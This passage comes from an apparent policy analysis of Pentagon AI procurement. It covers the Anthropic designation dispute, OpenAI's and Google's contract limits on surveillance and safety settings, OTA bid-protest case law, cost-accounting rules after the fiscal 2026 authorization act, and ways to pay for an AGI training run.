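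On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to.

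### OpenAI's different terms

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. It said the deal ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits resemble those the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

Tillipman attributes the difference to who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and described its limits in terms of existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon interprets first and often alone. OpenAI could object to an interpretation, but only after the military had used the model.

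After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new contract wording on March 2. The new wording barred the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with data the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

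Laperruque (2026) argues in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could leave a large gap in the agreement's limits on surveillance. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, the military would have collected data on nearly a million Americans without intending to. The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Under that definition, the military could use an AI model to search a purchased database for Americans without breaking the agreement.

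OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract wording. It says it runs its models only in the cloud, operates its own monitoring and has security-cleared staff involved. Unlike a contract clause, these controls could stop a prohibited use as it happens. But in his January memo, Hegseth also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman notes that this leaves open whether the company or the Pentagon would prevail if OpenAI's controls blocked something the law allows.

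Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a released version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates." A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version with that number on February 6. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon agrees.

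The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. OpenAI's explanation may well be correct, but the government's lawyer could not reliably identify the text of a contract worth up to $200 million.

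### The agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for AI on classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), and Reflection AI (a startup that had not yet announced a commercial product). SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that it was unclear which products the agreements covered. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* later reported eight companies.

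The public knows less about these agreements than about those of 2025. The Intercept has received only OpenAI's document for classified networks and is waiting for the others. An amendment dated February 27 lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands. It also contains a section titled "System Oversight," which the government fully redacted. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' classified agreements.

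Google's classified agreement provides for changes to its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Google said it remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, but did not explain how it would act on that commitment if the Pentagon asked for a change Google thought went too far.

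### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected and appointed officials decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that he found its concerns "understandable" but had other suppliers that had never raised them. His January memo also ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not fully behave as people intend. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the Pentagon. He argues that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses, but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

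This argument is serious, and it grows stronger as the military comes to depend on a model. Officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. But the argument only partly fits the dispute with Anthropic. The company had no technical access to the model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. OpenAI says it has more technical control over its models than Anthropic had, and the Pentagon still accepted it as a supplier, so the Pentagon seems to have objected mainly to Anthropic claiming a right to set limits, rather than to its practical ability to interfere.

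Anthropic argued that a developer knows best where its model fails. Amodei said Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of the models and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, but weaker for surveillance, where the dispute was partly about what the law ought to allow. OpenAI said its agreement had better safeguards than Anthropic's and that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Amodei called OpenAI's agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo.

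Other critics doubt that any of these agreements restrains the military much. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge University, told The Intercept that the companies had advertised firm limits long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. Tillipman objects more broadly to "regulation by contract," her term for setting the rules on military AI through private agreements that bind only the two parties and that they can change at any time. She wants Congress and the courts to settle such questions.

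The freedom to negotiate first helped Anthropic, which wrote limits into its early agreements that no procurement rule required. It later helped the Pentagon, which could demand the removal of those limits without publishing a standard clause for other companies and the public to examine. Hegseth's memo set a common phrase, but the terms around it still varied by company. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, went further by drafting a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing lawful government requests on the basis of a company's own policies.

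A bill for an AGI program could set the most important limits in law and require the agency to publish the contract clauses that apply them. The program would lose some flexibility, and the limits might soon become outdated. But companies would know the terms before they invested, and neither side could reopen the same dispute every time the agency amended an agreement.

### Why these agreements do not fund an AGI program

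Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. A funding round gives a rough idea of how much money a leading AI company needs, though it doesn't measure the cost of developing a model. The Pentagon's $200 million limit was less than 1 percent of the amount Anthropic raised, and the $2 million it obligated at the start was about one fifteen-thousandth. The full $800 million available across all four agreements would have been less than 3 percent.

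If an advanced AI chip costs $30,000, $200 million would buy fewer than 7,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The Commission had already described a scale of 100,000 chips in 2024, which would cost $3 billion at the same price.

The agreements also pay for different work than an AGI program would require. The companies had developed their models with private money, and the Pentagon wanted to adapt those models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, logistics and office work. The CDAO called this a "commercial-first" approach. The main products were prototypes, training sessions, briefings and exercises. An AGI program would need to pay for research and large amounts of computing, set tests for new capabilities, and decide who would control the resulting model.

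The agreements overlap somewhat with AGI development. The contracts mention the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models," and the Pentagon's test data could help a company improve its next model. Google also offered access to its training chips. But refining a model for military work is much cheaper than developing a new one, and no reported term required any company to build AGI.

The small sums may also help explain why the Pentagon resorted to threats. Withholding $2 million would have little effect on a company with billions of dollars from investors. The designation could cause a much larger loss by driving away other customers that did business with the military. Anthropic told the appeals court that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If a program paid most of a company's development costs, the government would have more bargaining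 power from its payments, but it would also have more to lose if the company withdrew.

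## Keeping suppliers in competition

The Pentagon still needed Claude for a time after it canceled Anthropic's contracts, even though it had agreements with three other leading AI companies. An agency can refuse a company's price or terms only if another supplier is ready to do the same work, and an AGI program could lose that ability at several points.

### Where the choice narrows

The company that wins a competition for a small prototype can receive the production work without a new competition, so the first competition may decide who gets a much larger order. Other companies may ignore it because the prototype itself involves little money.

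Consortia limit competition to their members. GAO reported in 2022 that they received over $24 billion from fiscal 2019 through 2021, nearly two-thirds of the Pentagon's prototype OTA money. Some are very large, such as the one for aviation and missiles, which has had more than 1,200 members. The risk for an AGI program is that one of the few companies able to do the work has not joined and so never receives the request.

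A multiyear contract shuts out rivals for longer. If the Pentagon signed the contract for $2 billion of computing a year from fiscal 2028 through 2032, a new cloud company could not compete for that work until 2033 unless its price was low enough to make up for the cancellation fee.

### Two standards for competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires full and open competition for ordinary FAR contracts, which means any qualified company may bid. An agency that wants to skip competition must rely on an exception in the law and normally has to justify doing so in writing.

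That act does not apply to OTAs. For a prototype, section 4022 requires competition only as far as practicable and largely lets the agency decide what form it takes. The main check is that an agency that awards the prototype without competition loses the power to award follow-on production the same way.

The FAR standard protects a company's chance to bid, but it does not guarantee the government several suppliers. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to give its large JEDI cloud contract to a single company. Oracle argued that this was illegal, and GAO rejected its protest that November in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018). If Congress wants two suppliers of computing for an AGI program, it has to explicitly require them, whichever kind of agreement the agency uses.

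### How a $2.4 million prototype became a $950 million deal

Oracle had won a different protest six months earlier. *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), which GAO decided in May, concerned an Army OTA with REAN Cloud, a smaller company, to move military software to the cloud.

The contest began in March 2017, when the Pentagon's innovation unit posted a short notice on its website for 12 days. The notice combined the needs of three military offices, including US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. Twenty-one companies replied. Officials compared each reply with the notice but not with the other replies, then chose five companies to give presentations. Four did, and officials asked two of them for full proposals. REAN's technical proposal arrived three days late and its price more than three weeks late, but the Army accepted both.

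In May 2017 the Army signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement with REAN to move six of the command's applications. Work added in August raised the value to $9 million. The following February the Army gave REAN a production OTA worth up to $950 million, which other parts of the Pentagon could also use. The command estimated the cost at about $117 million.

The Army argued that Oracle had no right to protest because it had not replied to the notice. GAO disagreed because the notice had misdescribed the work. The notice listed mapping services that the command did not want, and it allowed for government-run servers although the command wanted only a commercial cloud. An earlier general announcement had mentioned "possible follow-on production," but GAO found this too vague to tell companies what to expect.

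GAO then upheld the protest on two grounds. The law required the prototype agreement to provide for a production award, which it did not, and REAN had not finished the work added in August. GAO recommended that the Army end the production agreement. The Army could then hold a new competition, justify an award without competition, or check whether its OTA authority allowed some other award. The Pentagon had already ordered the ceiling cut to $65 million, nine days after Oracle filed its protest.

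GAO reviews only whether an agency had the authority to use an OTA, so it did not decide whether REAN was the best company for the job. In 2019 it dismissed MD Helicopters' protest over how the Army had judged the company's proposal for a new attack reconnaissance aircraft. Solosky and McCarty (2025), in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)*, advise companies that GAO will not hear most complaints about OTA awards.

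The Oracle decision might not prevent a similar surprise in an AGI program, because current law does not require the original request for proposals to mention production. A bill could require the request to state the likely size of any production order, so that companies know what they would give up by not competing.

### What the courts will hear

A company can also file a protest with the US Court of Federal Claims. The court can hear alleged violations of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement," but Congress defined OTAs as something other than contracts. The court's judges therefore have to decide how closely a prototype is tied to a later purchase, and they have disagreed. Bonilla (2025), in *Raytheon Company v. United States*, reviewed the earlier rulings before making his own.

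| Case | What the agency wanted | Could the company protest? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (2019) | Rocket prototypes that private customers could also use | No | The Air Force planned a separate, open contest for launches |
| Kinemetrics (2021) | Seismic equipment to monitor nuclear treaties | Yes | The request led directly to an award |
| Hydraulics International (2022) | Ground power units for helicopters | Yes | The prototype helped settle what the Army needed to buy, even though a later order was not certain |
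| Independent Rough Terrain Center (2024) | Production of military vehicles after a prototype | Yes | The Army was acquiring goods and services |
| Raytheon (February 2025) | A missile to intercept hypersonic weapons | Yes | The OTA was meant to give the government a product |
| Telesto (June 2025) | Software to replace five Army business systems | Only in part | The court could not review how the Army judged the prototypes |

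The last two cases matter most for an AGI program because in both the agency eliminated companies in stages. The Missile Defense Agency started with three companies in 2021, cut one in 2022 and dropped Raytheon in September 2024, leaving only Northrop Grumman. Raytheon complained that the agency had used criteria it never announced. Judge Bonilla let the case proceed. He wrote that billions of dollars in yearly awards "cannot evade judicial scrutiny" and called his court the "de facto forum" for such protests.

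The Army's software contest narrowed the field over seven steps from six companies to four, three, two and finally one, Accenture. Telesto, the last company eliminated, alleged that Accenture had faked part of a demonstration. In *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Hertling held that a company can challenge the decision to use an OTA at the outset, but that an "effective jurisdictional blackout" then prevents the court from hearing challenges until the prototype stage ends and the agency decides to buy. Even then, the court can consider only whether the agency broke a law, a regulation or the program's own published rules. He reasoned that full court review would be inappropriate because Congress had exempted OTAs from most procurement law to keep them flexible. He also examined Telesto's complaints in case he was wrong about the court's powers, and rejected them all.

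Suppose an AGI program starts with four companies and drops one after a year because officials think its model is unsafe. Under Bonilla's approach, the company could sue immediately and argue that officials had never announced the safety test they used. Under Hertling's approach, it might have to wait years to sue, until the agency bought the winner's system, and could not then argue simply that officials had judged its model badly. By then the program would have spent most of its money on the winner, so a ruling in the company's favor would be of little use.

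Hertling also noticed that a Pentagon regulation limited prototype OTAs to projects directly relevant to weapons, although section 4022 is broader. He thought the Army's business software probably did not qualify, but Telesto had not raised the point. A rival could raise it against an AI prototype for office work or scientific research, so the sponsor of an AGI bill should make sure the regulation matches the law.

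Neither opinion binds the court's other judges, as Bell's *The Telesto Decision* points out about Hertling's. When Hertling ruled, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the court, had not squarely settled the matter. Another judge of the Court of Federal Claims has also agreed that the court can hear some OTA protests. *Blue Water, Murky Seas*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called that decision the court's broadest claim yet.

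In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit ruled that Percipient.ai, an AI company that had not bid for a contract, could not challenge how the agency carried it out. The ruling did not concern an OTA, but it suggests that a company hoping to supply a bidder with chips or models would have trouble bringing a case of its own.

Companies can also lose time finding the right court. After GAO dismissed its protest, MD Helicopters sued in a federal court in Arizona, which ruled that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. SpaceX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which transferred the case to a federal court in California, where SpaceX lost. For an AGI program, Congress could avoid this delay by naming one court and giving an eliminated company a short period, perhaps ten days, to argue that the agency had not followed its published tests. The other companies could keep working in the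 meantime. Officials would lose some freedom to change the tests as the technology developed, and that freedom is a large part of the reason for using an OTA.

### What the spending figures can support

Ten vendors received $35.9 billion, or 57 percent, of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon obligated through prototype and production OTAs from fiscal 2021 through 2024, according to GAO's 2025 review. Four of the ten, which received $24.5 billion, manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members, so the spending is less concentrated than the 57 percent suggests.

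The other six vendors received $11.4 billion directly, or 18 percent of all the OTA money. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, all traditional defense contractors, received $8.2 billion of that. Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca, both of which the law counts as nontraditional, received the other $3.2 billion. The largest companies' real share could be higher, because they can also win projects through consortia, and the Pentagon's records do not always list the members that did the work.

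A similar weakness affects the finding that about 94 percent of the money went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation. The Pentagon does not know how much of that $59 billion the nontraditional companies received. If a traditional contractor held a $1 billion agreement and paid a nontraditional partner $50 million for a key sensor, the whole $1 billion would count toward the 94 percent.

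Between 80 and 85 percent of the members of four consortia were nontraditional companies, and such companies led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded from 2021 through 2023. This is better evidence that new suppliers get real work, but the figures count projects rather than dollars, so a few large agreements with traditional contractors could still be worth more than many small ones. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a process by December 2025 to track the number and value of awards to nontraditional companies and small businesses.

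These figures don't measure whether OTAs have reduced competition for Pentagon work, and neither the data gaps GAO identified nor the risks created by the rules prove that they have. Measuring the effect would require comparing how many companies bid for similar work under OTAs and under FAR contracts, and how prices differed.

### Bidders who would otherwise stay away

Supporters can argue that OTAs increase competition, because a contest open to every company does little good if FAR terms keep the best ones from entering. Army officials told GAO that their plans for some weapons after a successful prototype depend partly on whether their nontraditional suppliers are able and willing to work under a FAR contract.

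OTAs have also funded competition between suppliers. In September 2023 the Space Force gave prototype agreements to four teams, which are competing to build a control system for missile-warning satellites. The Army used three prototype agreements to start developing an air-defense vehicle. The Army's plan to reopen the headset competition shows that a production award does not have to exclude rivals permanently.

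These examples show that agencies can run strong contests with OTAs, though nobody knows which of the companies would have competed for an ordinary contract. Attracting a nontraditional company is also a modest achievement, because the legal category includes companies as large as Microsoft. The leading AI companies have already signed OTAs, and the fiscal 2026 authorization act now exempts nontraditional companies from several cost rules in ordinary contracts too. For an AGI program, attracting these companies is probably easier than keeping at least two of them as the program becomes more expensive.

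### A contest among a few AI companies

Very few companies can train frontier models, so even a full and open competition might bring an AGI program only a handful of serious bids. If four companies could do the work and two refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, the government would have only two to choose from.

Parallel awards, in which the agency pays several companies to work on the same problem, are the most direct protection against dependence on one supplier. The Pentagon made four such agreements in 2025, but its continued need for Claude shows their limits. A second supplier is useful in a dispute with the first only if its model already works on the same networks and staff know how to use it. An AGI program would have to pay for this preparation as well as for the research.

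Paying several companies to the end would cost too much, so the agency could eliminate some in stages. Suppose it divided $10 billion like this:

| Stage | Companies | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Second | 2 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Third | 1 | $6 billion | $6 billion |

The three losing companies would receive $2.25 billion between them, and the winner would receive $7.75 billion. On price alone, the contest would pay for itself only if a company without rivals would have charged at least 29 percent more for the winner's work. That is a high bar, but the contest would also leave the program with another approach if one company's failed in the second stage. The government could recover more of the cost by negotiating rights to use the losers' research.

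When an agency narrows the field to one company matters as much as how many companies it starts with. The Missile Defense Agency chose Northrop Grumman about six years before it expected to finish developing the interceptor's technology, so it will have no rival design to turn to during that work. An AGI program could make the same mistake by choosing a winner on early test results. It would be safer to keep two companies until they have built systems that an independent team can test, even if each gets a smaller budget.

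An AI company that loses a government contest can keep improving its models for commercial customers, while a missile maker that loses a contest for an interceptor may have no other buyer and may break up its team. The agency could therefore open each stage to newcomers and to companies it had eliminated earlier. The companies already in the program would have less certainty, and a newcomer might need months to get security clearances, but the program would not depend on a choice the agency made years earlier, when the technology was less advanced.

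Separate competitions for computing and for models would also help. If the agency bought both through a single award, an AI company without its own data centers would need a cloud partner, and a company such as Google, which has both, would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its model. With separate awards, more companies could bid to supply the computing, and the agency could replace the model developer without giving up the data center.

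Buying computing separately from model development has drawbacks. Developers adapt their models to particular chips, so the models may not run well on the chips the agency has bought. The agency would also have to coordinate the two suppliers, and might have to pay a developer for waiting if the computing arrived late. It could reduce the risk of a mismatch by letting model developers help specify the hardware before the computing contest, as long as no developer that also sold computing could write the requirements to suit itself.

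The agency could commit only part of its expected computing need to a multiyear contract. If it needed $2 billion of computing a year, it might sign a five-year contract for $1.2 billion a year and seek new bids each year for the remaining $800 million. It would lose some of the discount that a larger commitment would earn, but new cloud companies would have a reason to keep bidding, and the agency would learn each year how far the market price had fallen below the price in its long contract.

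## Checking what the government pays

An agency can use yearly bids to check the price of computing, but once an AGI program has narrowed to one model developer, the agency has no rival offer to compare with that developer's price. Procurement law addresses this by requiring the company to give the government access to its cost records. These requirements cover fewer contracts now than they did in 2025, and they apply to an OTA only if officials negotiate them into the agreement.

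### Opening the books

Suppose the Pentagon wants a company to carry out a training run, the long computing job that produces a new AI model. Only one company offers to do it, for $900 million. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the company would have to supply certified cost or pricing data before the two sides agreed on a price. Dan Ramish, a contracts lawyer, explains in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) that this data covers every fact a careful buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation, such as suppliers' quotes and management decisions that affect costs.

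If the company had a quote for chips at $25,000 each but based its price on $30,000, it would have to disclose the quote. Hiding it would cost the government $50 million on 10,000 chips. The company must certify that its data are current, accurate and complete. If the data are not, the government can reduce the price and charge interest, and the company may face a fraud case.

The cost accounting standards govern how a company divides its costs among its customers, which would matter a great deal for a data center that serves both the government and commercial clients. Suppose the center costs $1 billion a year to run and the government uses 30 percent of the computing. If the company divided the cost by computing hours, it would charge the government $300 million. But if the government pays higher prices than other customers and so provides 40 percent of the revenue, dividing the cost by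 revenue would raise the charge to $400 million. The standards require the company to choose a method and apply it consistently, so it can't switch whenever another method would bring in more.

Two more sets of rules apply mainly when the government reimburses a company's costs. The FAR's cost principles, about 75 pages long, list what the government will not pay for, such as lobbying, sports tickets and, since 1986, alcohol. They also contain complicated rules on pay, which would probably cause an AI company more trouble. The Pentagon's business system rules cover a contractor's accounting, estimating and purchasing, and officials can withhold part of each payment if they find serious weaknesses.

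Finally, a FAR contract lets the government end the work whenever it chooses, as long as it pays for what the company has done and the cost of shutting the work down. An agency that discovers a bad price halfway through can therefore end the contract. The Commerce Department did not have that right in its agreement with Natcast.

In an OTA, officials have to bargain for each of these protections. GAO can normally examine the company's records on agreements above $5 million, but that helps only after the government has agreed to the price.

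### Commercial purchases and nontraditional companies

FAR contracts for commercial products are exempt from many of the same checks, on the theory that a company selling to many customers can't easily overcharge one of them because officials can compare its offer with market prices. This works well for ordinary cloud computing, which many companies buy, but poorly for a training run designed for one agency, because no one else has bought the same thing.

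Section 3457 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets an agency head treat anything a nontraditional defense contractor provides as commercial, even if it has no commercial market. For years, these contractors' relief from the main cost rules depended on an official's choice, but section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act made it mandatory, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*.

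The table shows how the checks apply to Pentagon purchases after that change.

| Check | FAR contract, traditional company | FAR contract, nontraditional company | FAR contract, commercial product | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cost or pricing data | Above $10 million, unless competition sets the price | Exempt | Exempt | Only if negotiated |
| Cost principles | Mainly when the government reimburses costs | Exempt | Not normally | Only if negotiated |
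| Business system rules | Yes, on larger contracts | Exempt | Not normally | Only if negotiated |
| Cost accounting standards | Above $35 million, with exceptions | The same | Exempt | Only if negotiated |
| Government can end the work at will | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if negotiated |

Most leading AI companies probably belong in the second or third column. For them, a FAR contract no longer guarantees the Pentagon much more information about costs than an OTA does.

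### What the fiscal 2026 act changed

The act raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million. The higher threshold applies to contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). (TINA is the old abbreviation for the law on certified data.) Older contracts keep the lower threshold, so both will remain in use for years.

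The accounting standards now apply at $35 million per contract instead of $2.5 million. The threshold for full coverage, which requires a company to follow every standard, doubled to $100 million. Both changes took effect on October 1, 2026, according to GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards*.

These thresholds would mainly affect an AGI program's smaller suppliers, because its main contracts would be far above them. The Cost Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standards, estimated that the $35 million threshold would exempt about 60 percent of the business units the standards covered but leave more than 90 percent of the dollars covered. Its *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) estimates that the $100 million threshold would reduce the number of organizations under full coverage from 773 to 564, while the value of their contracts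 over five years would fall only from $1.22 trillion to $1.21 trillion.

Section 1826 matters much more because it has no dollar threshold. The provision, a note to the U.S. Code section *Nontraditional Defense Contractor*, exempts such contractors from submitting certified data and from the cost principles and business system rules on Pentagon "contracts, subcontracts, or agreements." Ramish cited a George Mason University estimate that all but 7.5 percent of the defense industry could qualify as nontraditional.

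Officials can still apply the rules to a nontraditional company through a waiver, but the head of the contracting office or a senior deputy must approve it in writing, and the Pentagon must notify Congress within 60 days. *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (The Government Contractor, 2026), by two lawyers who advise defense contractors, predicts that few offices will seek a waiver for a routine award. A multibillion-dollar AI contract would not be routine, but officials would be under pressure to sign it quickly. If Congress wanted certified data from an AGI contractor, it would do better to require the data in the bill than to rely on an official to seek a waiver.

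Even with the exemption, officials must find the price fair and reasonable, and they can ask for other information to support that finding. But The Government Contractor expects them to use price analysis, which compares an offer with catalog prices and similar sales, instead of examining the company's costs. For the $900 million training run, the Pentagon could check the price of the computing this way. It would have little to compare with the price of the research, or with any amount the company added for the risk of failure.

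The act also leaves AI companies with a reason to prefer OTAs. Section 1826 gives no exemption from the accounting standards, so a noncommercial contract that reimbursed $900 million of costs could bring a company under full coverage. The company would then lose its nontraditional status, and the exemptions that come with it, for new Pentagon work until a year after it finished the contract. An OTA carries no such risk unless the company agrees to follow the standards. The company could also avoid the risk by signing the contract through a separate subsidiary, because the legal test applies to each entity rather than the whole corporate group. The Government Contractor warns that new regulations might rule this out.

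### The Pentagon wants more data and simpler rules

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon tried to loosen its accounting rules and to learn more about its suppliers' costs. On July 31 two senior officials asked companies how to reduce data and audit requirements (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms*). The Cost Accounting Standards Board had just issued a rule that abolished two of its standards and most of two others (Smith 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). By September the Pentagon planned to move from cost accounting to generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules companies use for their public accounts (Cohn 2026, *Pentagon to start using U.S. GAAP instead of cost accounting*).

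This would make the Pentagon easier to do business with. But GAAP is designed to measure a company's overall results, while the cost accounting standards are designed to assign costs to particular contracts. In the data center example, GAAP accounts would show that the center cost $1 billion to run, but not whether the government owed $300 million or $400 million of it.

Yet on August 18 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) ordered officials to obtain actual cost information on purchases of $10 million or more, whether or not the law required the company to certify it. His memo, *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026), covers subcontractors and exempts only commercial off-the-shelf items. Feinberg also wants software that would pull the figures directly from companies' financial systems.

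*Pentagon Memo Seeks Automated Access to Defense Contractor Financial Systems* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association, an industry group, objected that such access could slow purchases and discourage new suppliers. John Ferrari, a retired general, thought such a system might simply standardize how companies report their costs.

The memo mentions neither OTAs nor section 1826, so it is unclear how much data an AI company would have to provide. Congress exempted nontraditional companies from certifying their data, but officials may still ask for uncertified data. A company that doesn't track its costs by contract may have little to give them. The memo also reports that contractors are late with thousands of cost reports they already owe. An AGI program would need people to collect and read the figures, whatever reporting its agreement required.

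### Who pays when a training run costs too much

The way the government pays can matter more than the accounting rules. Suppose the company expects the training run to cost $900 million, but the cost could be anywhere from $700 million to $1.2 billion, depending on how often the run fails and has to restart. The Pentagon could offer any of three deals:

- Milestone payments: four fixed payments of $250 million each, $1 billion in all. The extra $100 million covers profit and risk.
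- Cost sharing: the government pays two-thirds of whatever the run costs and the company pays the rest.
- Cost reimbursement: the government pays the full cost plus a fixed fee of $60 million.

| Deal | If the run costs $700 million | If it costs $900 million | If it costs $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payments | Government pays $1 billion, company gains $300 million | Government pays $1 billion, company gains $100 million | Government pays $1 billion, company loses $200 million |
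| Cost sharing | Government pays $467 million, company $233 million | Government pays $600 million, company $300 million | Government pays $800 million, company $400 million |
| Cost reimbursement | Government pays $760 million, company gains $60 million | Government pays $960 million, company gains $60 million | Government pays $1.26 billion, company gains $60 million |

If the run costs $1.2 billion, it exceeds the estimate by $300 million. With milestone payments, the company pays the full overrun. With cost sharing, the government pays $200 million of the overrun and the company pays $100 million. With cost reimbursement, the government pays all of it.

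Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency does not have to find another $300 million, and the company can normally stop when it has spent the money the agency has committed. Officials would then have to add money, if Congress had appropriated enough, or accept a partly trained model.

Milestone payments are not obviously more expensive than cost reimbursement, even with the extra $100 million. If the low and high costs were equally likely, the government would pay an average of $1.01 billion under cost reimbursement, almost the same as the fixed $1 billion. Under cost reimbursement, the government would also have to check the company's spending, and the company would have less reason to keep costs down.

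The deals also need different checks. If the company wrongly charged $50 million of commercial work to the project, the government would lose $50 million under cost reimbursement and $33 million under cost sharing. It would lose nothing under milestone payments, because the price is fixed. But if the company had put that $50 million into its original estimate, the fixed price might be $50 million too high. Certified data are therefore most useful before the parties agree on a fixed price, while accounting rules and audits are most useful when the government pays costs as they arise.

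Cost sharing has a further weakness when a company contributes computing instead of cash. The company might value the computing at its list price of $300 million, although supplying it cost only $200 million. Its real share would be a quarter of the total cost instead of a third. An OTA that relies on cost sharing should specify how the parties will value computing time.

The hard part of milestone payments is choosing the milestones. If the Pentagon paid for installing the chips and then for reaching the halfway point of the training run, it could spend $500 million and receive no usable model. Putting more of the money into a final payment, due when the model passes an independent test, would protect the government better. The company would then need more money of its own, and might refuse the deal if it thought passing the test was beyond its control. Officials would also have to stick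 to the milestones, which the Commerce Department did not do with Intel.

None of the three deals requires an OTA, because officials can write all of them into a FAR contract. An OTA adds freedom to set the surrounding terms, such as whose accounting methods apply and when the company may leave.

### Why ten weapons programs planned to leave OTAs

Ten of the 18 weapons programs in GAO's 2025 review had moved or planned to move from prototype OTAs to FAR contracts. Officials said one reason was better insight into costs. They said FAR clauses can require a company to supply data to justify its price, and that the Pentagon's auditors are easier to bring in under a FAR contract. One official who had run a production OTA thought the government would have negotiated a better deal under a FAR contract, partly because the contractor would have had to reveal more about its proposed costs.

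The ten do not show what OTA prices are like overall. GAO chose the 18 from Army air defense, Army long-range weapons and military space programs, and says the sample cannot be generalized. The official who expected a better deal was describing one agreement and had no second price to compare.

Some of the ten programs also had little choice, because their weapons were not ready for production when the prototype agreements ended. In other cases, Army officials wanted to stay with OTAs, but their leaders said the programs were too expensive for that. Officials also mentioned habit, since people who manage major weapons are used to FAR contracts.

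GAO published the review in September 2025, three months before section 1826 became law. The argument about cost data still holds for Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which led many of these programs. It is weaker for a nontraditional AI company, which would not have to certify its costs under a FAR contract today either.

Using a consortium adds a management fee. The managing organizations GAO examined in 2022 kept between 0.7 and 21.3 percent of the value of the projects they handled. At those rates, the fee on a $100 million AI project could range from $700,000 to $21.3 million, so officials should compare it with the cost of running the competition themselves.

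### Future Combat Systems

The Army's most expensive OTA was for Future Combat Systems, a plan to link new armored vehicles, drones and sensors through one network. The Army signed the development agreement with Boeing in 2003 for about $15 billion and expanded it to about $21 billion a year later. It chose an OTA because it expected the design to keep changing. Under the agreement, the Army reimbursed Boeing's costs and paid it a fee, but did not impose the usual requirements for certified data and cost accounting.

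In March 2005 Senator John McCain held hearings at which he questioned why a program of that size, led by one of the country's largest defense contractors, needed an agreement meant to attract new companies. In April the Army announced that it would switch to a FAR contract, and it completed the switch in 2006.

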